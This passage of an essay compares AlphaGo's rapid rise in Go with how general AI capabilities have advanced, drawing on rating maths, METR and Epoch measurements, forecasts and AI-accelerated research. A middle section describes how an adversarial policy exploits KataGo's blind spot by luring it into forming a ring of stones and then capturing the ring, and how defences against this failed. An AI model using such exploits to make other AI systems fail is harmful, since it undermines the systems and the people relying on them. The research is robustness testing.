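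A wider band gives a longer time. Suppose the contest is open as long as the weaker side can win at least one game in twenty. The program then has to gain 1,022 points to get from one edge of the band to the other, and

time in the band = 1,022 points ÷ points gained per year

Crossing the human range takes nine months at DeepMind's pace of about 1,400 points a year. It takes five years at the 200 points a year that Christiano assumed for earlier Go programs, and twenty at the 50 points a year typical of chess. AlphaGo crossed the range quickly mainly because it was improving so fast. A narrow human range can't be the whole explanation, because the range was just as narrow for the slower programs.

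### The range that matters for general AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work on decisive leads came up earlier, described a puzzle to Christiano. If general AI followed the history of Go, it would first compete with the average person, and then years or decades later some project would go through the rest of the human range in a few months. Kokotajlo felt this couldn't be right.

Christiano answered that Go programs took decades to cross the human range only if the range starts with people who don't play. He preferred to ask how good people would become if everyone trained extensively. He guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan, and that about ten stones would separate an unusually bad trained player from the best in the world. He also guessed that doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's would add about one stone of strength. On those guesses, gaining ten stones would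 take a network 2^10, or roughly 1,000, times larger.

Ten stones below the best professionals is around 1 kyu or 1 dan. If programs gained one grade a year before Zen reached 5 dan, they were at that level around 2006 or 2007, so they took nine or ten years to cross Christiano's range. His range is probably the fairer comparison for a job that people train for, since an employer choosing between a program and an accountant doesn't need to know how the program compares with someone who has never studied accounting.

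Christiano used his argument about neglected fields to explain the rapid progress of the last few months, so he did not expect general AI to progress in the same way. The nine-month estimate supports him on Go, but his conclusion about general AI depends on whether money and effort set the pace.

Someone later revived the argument by suggesting that Go programs had gone "instantly" from poor training opponents to far better ones than any human. A reader who knew the Go world disagreed, pointing out that people were already practising against Zen in 2011 and that by about 2014 it was useful even to candidates for professional certification. This reader also thought Lee had been right to believe he could beat the October version of AlphaGo. DeepMind's ratings support this, since they imply that Lee would have won nearly nine games in ten.

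Another participant quoted a popular summary in which Go programs went from worse than children to better than anyone in eighteen years, and from never having beaten a professional to overwhelming champion in six months. The reader agreed that the summary was accurate but objected that it left out the years when programs played at a strong amateur level, and so made the progress look more abrupt than it was.

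Part of that abruptness comes from counting only even games. Crazy Stone's rating was 979 points below Fan's, so it should have won about one even game in 280. If it had then improved by a steady 200 points a year, its chance of winning would have been 3 percent after two years and about 50 percent after five. Someone who checked only whether a program had beaten a professional would have seen almost nothing for years, then a rapid change. Handicap games give earlier warning because they show progress while the program is still far behind.

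### The fourth game and the Kasparov Window

All these dates are based on the assumption that a program has surpassed people once it wins most of its games against them. Lee's win in the fourth game made Yudkowsky doubt this and describe a "Kasparov Window" in which people can still exploit a stronger machine's flaws.

Before that game he had used a much stricter standard. He wrote that thinking you can spot AlphaGo's mistakes is like thinking you can see an exploitable pattern in stock prices with the naked eye. By this standard, if an expert disagrees with the program's move, we should conclude that the expert has misjudged the position. A program can meet the standard without playing perfectly, as long as no human can identify its mistakes.

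AlphaGo played plainly bad moves after Lee's 78th move in game 4. One game couldn't show whether the cause was a fundamental flaw or a surface bug, and Yudkowsky said that nobody yet knew. He expected an answer within a few years, once some Go programs were unambiguously superhuman and free of such bugs.

By mid-2017 Go programs seemed to have passed beyond the human range. Master had won all its published games against individual professionals, and Lee later called AI an "entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, 2023). But in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, repeatedly beat KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo.

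### KataGo's blind spot

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how Pelrine and his colleagues looked for a weakness in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

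The team's first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. The team then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, which produced a more serious attack. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

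The adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which the team estimates KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games with ten million simulations a move, which take over an hour on a good home computer.

Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it isn't a strong Go player in any ordinary sense. No set of Elo ratings fits these results. The adversary's 97 percent score against KataGo should put it about 600 points above KataGo, which is far above any amateur, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Elo still describes ordinary games well, but a program's rating is a poor predictor of how it will do against someone who is looking for its weaknesses.

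Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo on a public server, and won even after giving it nine handicap stones. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. These wins match Yudkowsky's description of the Kasparov Window almost exactly, and the programs were much stronger than the AlphaGo that lost a game to Lee.

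The weakness in KataGo took a long time to find. The program had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to study, but the team that found the weakness knew of nobody who had exploited it before. Training the adversary took 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo, and the team could practise against a copy of KataGo for as long as it liked. Lee had no such access to AlphaGo, and people facing a secret system probably wouldn't either, although an attack learned on a public program may carry over to a private one. A hidden flaw like this gives them no extra warning, because the program already wins every ordinary game before anyone finds the flaw.

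### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded quickly, and from December 2022 started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They wanted a program that no opponent could lead into a losing blunder a human would avoid, and that no adversary trained with little compute could reliably beat. Besides KataGo's own training, they tried nine alternating rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and the defender learned to stop them. They also trained a program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network used in earlier Go programs,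 in case that design caused the vulnerability.

Each defence stopped or weakened the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won many games. The table gives their results when the defending program ran 65,536 simulations a move.

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

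Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same ring. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not generalise from one to the next. Changing the type of network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself may never encounter positions that it has no reason to create.

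The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender when the defender ran 512 simulations a move, but only 4 percent when it ran 4,096. Learning to resist any one known attack also took little computation, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds in the experiments.

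These results have made some people reluctant to call Go programs superhuman. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues against the label because strong human players can beat the strongest programs. If "superhuman" means that no person can win by any method, the post is right about the programs tested so far. But a professional playing a normal game against KataGo will almost certainly lose, and a definition that ignores this leaves out most of what people wanted to know in 2016. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, called strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

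Wu's wording fits the evidence best, and it separates two dates that people often treat as one. Go programs became superhuman on average in 2016 or 2017, but in the worst case they still weren't superhuman by May 2024. The earlier date matters to a rival competing against a program in ordinary play, while anyone who plans to rely on a program that others may try to make fail should wait until it is superhuman in the worst case too.

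### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one under rules that helped him considerably. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) reports this as the first human victory over KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten it.

Shin Jin-seo started with two handicap stones against KataGo, worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours a game plus 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. After losing the first game badly, he chose an opening that filled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the second game by four and a half points, though at one point he thought he had lost it. In the third, he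 avoided fights, concentrated on territory and won by eleven and a half points, according to the Korean newspaper 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

Unlike Pelrine, Shin seems to have won by playing good Go, so the match is evidence about KataGo's lead in ordinary play. If two stones made the match about even, that lead was worth roughly two stones under these time limits. On DeepMind's scale, where a stone was worth between 200 and 370 points at this level, Shin would then win between one in eleven and one in seventy games without a handicap. Three games are too few to establish that the match was even, because a player with a 30 percent chance of winning each game would still win such a series about 22 percent of the time. Even so, some people who follow AI were surprised that two stones were enough. According to an old saying among Go players, the best human is about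 three stones below God, which would leave little room for any program to get much further ahead.

Shin may also be stronger than the champions AlphaGo faced, since professionals have been studying with programs for years. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is the degree to which the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. It was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since, close to the level in games between strong programs.

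Tension describes a style of play rather than strength, and beginners' games are often tense too. The rise also began before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't be the only cause. But Cerioli and colleagues found that people still make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle game, while the programs' error rates stay low. That would explain why Shin did best when he kept the position simple. One unofficial estimate rates Shin about level with AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. If that estimate is right, the program would have only an even chance against Shin, the best player of 2026.

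## Whether general AI has since moved in jumps

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Yudkowsky suggested that the next sign of approaching general AI might be a similar jump in programming, to things "previously considered impossibly difficult for AI algorithms" but not to human level. He offered this as an example and gave no date, so it was hardly a firm forecast, but readers can compare it with AI's progress in programming since then.

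By early 2026, AI agents had written a C compiler and a web browser and ported a large game, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Each of these projects would take one person weeks or months. AI can clearly do such work now, but it is harder to say whether it gained the ability in a jump.

### Programming ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a programming task by how long it takes a skilled person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year.

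METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, was seven months. At that older rate, the step from one model to another is worth

months of progress = 7 × log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

The table applies this formula to some leading models. The GPT-5 figure comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from the AXRP podcast *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra.

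| Date | Model | Horizon | Months since previous row | Months of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | – | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 5 | 8 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 3.5 | 8 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 2.5 | 9 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | 9 | 8 |

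Models made 33 months of progress in 20 months, which put them a little over a year ahead of the old trend. The step to Opus 4.6 alone gained between six and seven months on that trend. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range would put it anywhere from slightly behind the old trend to two years ahead.

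Progress in the last row looks slow, probably because METR had added harder tasks. If the best horizon on the new tasks doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 5 hours in February 2026, not 12. Results from different versions of the test don't form a single scale, so the lead of a little over a year is a rough estimate.

It is far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, but almost nothing could pass that test in a field moving this fast. Ten years of doubling every seven months is 17 doublings, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 70 working years. Changes in the rate are more informative. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days.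 The already fast growth in programming ability has therefore become roughly twice as fast, and no single step stands out clearly from the noise.

Greenblatt had thought the best horizon might jump to eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Companies did expand it, but the best horizon that August was 2 hours 17 minutes. Models passed eight hours about six months later.

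Two reanalyses suggest that the change of slope is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the earlier trend covers the easier part of the scale and looks faster than it would if measured by difficulty. By that measure, the acceleration since then may be larger than the doubling times suggest.

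Yudkowsky picked the right field, but AI's programming ability has not jumped the way its Go ability did. He also underestimated how skilled AI would become. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

### General ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, covers a wider range of abilities. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

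On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate. However, a model's gain over the previous record can differ from its distance from the trend. If the trend value for that day had been 167, Fable 5.2 would have been seven points, or six months, ahead of the trend. If instead the previous record had been on trend but a year old, a five-point gain would have left the new model nine points, or almost eight months, behind.

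Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 was above the trend for earlier reasoning models but is only one data point. (Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.) Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Two high scores from different companies are better evidence of faster progress than one, but they are still weak evidence. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a jump of 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

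The larger change came when companies introduced reasoning models in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. For the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for older models. In this fit, reasoning models started above the older models' line and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the initial jump may not be real.

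If the old rate was a half or a third of 14 points a year, the 30 or so points gained from September 2024 to November 2026 equal about 4 to 6.5 years of progress at that rate. General AI would now be two to four years above its old trend, which is comparable to AlphaGo Fan's lead of three to six years over the trend in Go. But AlphaGo Fan's lead appeared in a single announcement by one company, while general AI's lead built up publicly over two years, through the work of several companies.

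However, part of the record is hidden, so an apparent jump in public results may have been gradual progress inside the company. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from public models alone one could argue that Anthropic jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks this account fails when the unreleased models are included, and that the whole line then looks steeper. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. People outside DeepMind had the same difficulty with AlphaGo, because they saw only the versions DeepMind chose to show.

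The acceleration may also be less general than the index suggests. Epoch found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by reinforcement. A fourth measure, in which models get five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it covers only about a year of older models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the horizons one would extrapolate from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

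*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a deeper problem with any such graph. Nobody has a scale on which one point always means the same amount of capability, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. Five points on Epoch's index may matter little at one level and a great deal at another.

### Sudden gains on single tasks

On individual benchmarks, results have often exceeded forecasts by a wide margin. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that models would solve 32 percent of it by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, as Todd recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast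 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

Scores can leap like this while ability rises steadily. Epoch's statistical model gives the chance that an AI answers a question correctly as

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented benchmark on which every question has b = 150 and a = 0.3. If ability rises by 7 points every six months, from 140 to 147, 154 and 161, the score goes from 5 percent to 29, 77 and 96 percent. Most of the gain comes within one year, although nothing about the underlying progress changed.

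An index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. When scores on one benchmark jump, scores on the easier ones are already near their maximum and scores on the harder ones are still low, so the index rises smoothly.

Converting a real benchmark's scores to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), removes the S-shape. The best FrontierMath score was 2 percent shortly before 2025, which is −3.9 in log-odds. It reached −0.4 at the end of 2025 and +2.8 in September 2026. The percentage score rose most in 2026, but the log-odds rose only slightly faster than in 2025, by 3.1 in nine months compared with 3.5 in about a year. The first rise was very uneven, though. FrontierMath jumped when OpenAI's o3 model took the best score from 2 to 24 percent at once, which accounts for 2.7 of the 3.5 points and equals eight or nine months of progress at the average pace.

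Todd's forecast implied a rise of only about 1 a year. He says he didn't know whether the faster trend after 2024 would last, and often forecast halfway between it and the old trend. He also hadn't fully appreciated that an improvement from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same group's forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. As with Go, how surprising the progress seems depends a good deal on which forecasters are asked and when.

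The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

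A forecast that was off by 28 years doesn't imply a 28-year discontinuity, because the researchers weren't extrapolating from earlier progress. Counting solved problems also hides progress until late, because a system that gets nine-tenths of the way through a proof scores the same as one that can't start. Counting wins against professionals in games without a handicap hid progress in Go in the same way.

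Even so, the people affected may experience a sudden jump. In METR's trials, developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that by early 2026 the trials had become unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. In about a year, AI had gone from slowing developers down to being something some of them didn't want to work without, although the measured trend had only become steeper.

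### Simple designs and accumulated content

Looking back in 2021 on his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had argued. He was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems", and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. In 2008 he had thought fast gains would need self-improvement or similar tricks, but he now thought they could come well before that. He concluded that AI might spend some time at interesting levels below superintelligence before any foom began, which partly favours the gradual side.

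Large language models perform a wide range of tasks with a fairly uniform design, which supports Yudkowsky on generality, but Hanson has not given up his wider position. In a March 2023 blog post, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he still argued that foom requires several unlikely assumptions, such as one system improving far faster than all others without its owners noticing.

On content he has a better case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, counts one great idea in the design of language models, the Transformer network of 2017. Improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have probably made training less than ten times as efficient, by its rough estimate, and much of the other progress came from better data. The post gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a test of reasoning and knowledge.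 Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The post suggests how that 600-fold saving might divide up:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

These factors are guesses, but if they are roughly right, data made the largest single contribution. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. In Hanson's terms, language models combine a simple architecture with an enormous amount of content. But he also expected developers to share content, and companies keep much of this data to themselves.

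Hanson's other test was the size of individual innovations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less computation. Most reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and occasionally one by a factor of 10. About thirteen of the small improvements multiply to a factor of 10. If small improvements are common enough, progress will look smooth from outside, but a company that finds a large one and keeps it secret could still gain a lead.

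### Gaps between leading developers

So far such leads have been short. Anthropic was the sole record holder on Epoch's index for about a week in November 2026. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had the longest time horizon, at 1 hour 32 minutes, until xAI's Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes. OpenAI then retook the record with GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Grok 4 lengthened the record by about a fifth, and GPT-5 by about a quarter. Rival models can be so close that Epoch is unsure which is more capable. In November 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra only a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

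DeepMind's first public version of AlphaGo was years ahead of other Go programs. The public models of the leading general AI companies are at most months apart, as Christiano's argument about crowded fields predicts. But a lead of a few months matters more than it used to. When task horizons double every 3.6 months, a company four months ahead has models that can handle tasks about twice as long as its rivals' models can.

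The public scores may also understate the real gaps, because companies use their best models internally before they release them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's own index, found progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before, but 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. If that difference were real and lasted, Anthropic would pull ahead of the field each year by about half a year of progress at the old rate. METR suggests that the index may instead have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

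### Self-improvement

Unlike AlphaGo, current models help design their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true multiple near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup.

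Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than double the research labour. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half the growth and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the pace with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic's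 staff informally report a speedup of about twelve.

The main question we can't yet test is whether this effect compounds. If AI has doubled the pace of progress once and it then stays at that level, three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again every year, three years will bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress. The two cases are identical in the first year, and there is only one year of data. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of the compounding case leads to superintelligence within a year.

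Judgment may be one bottleneck. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next requires similar judgment, and companies can't easily train models for it when they may wait months to learn whether a choice was good.

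Smooth progress so far is also little evidence against Yudkowsky's central claim. In 2021 he said that his firm prediction was about AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which he expected to improve itself explosively. He was less sure about systems the further they were below that level. Christiano expects weaker forms of self-improvement to come first and speed up progress gradually. The doubling at Anthropic looks like what Christiano described, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, and the two would disagree about what comes next.
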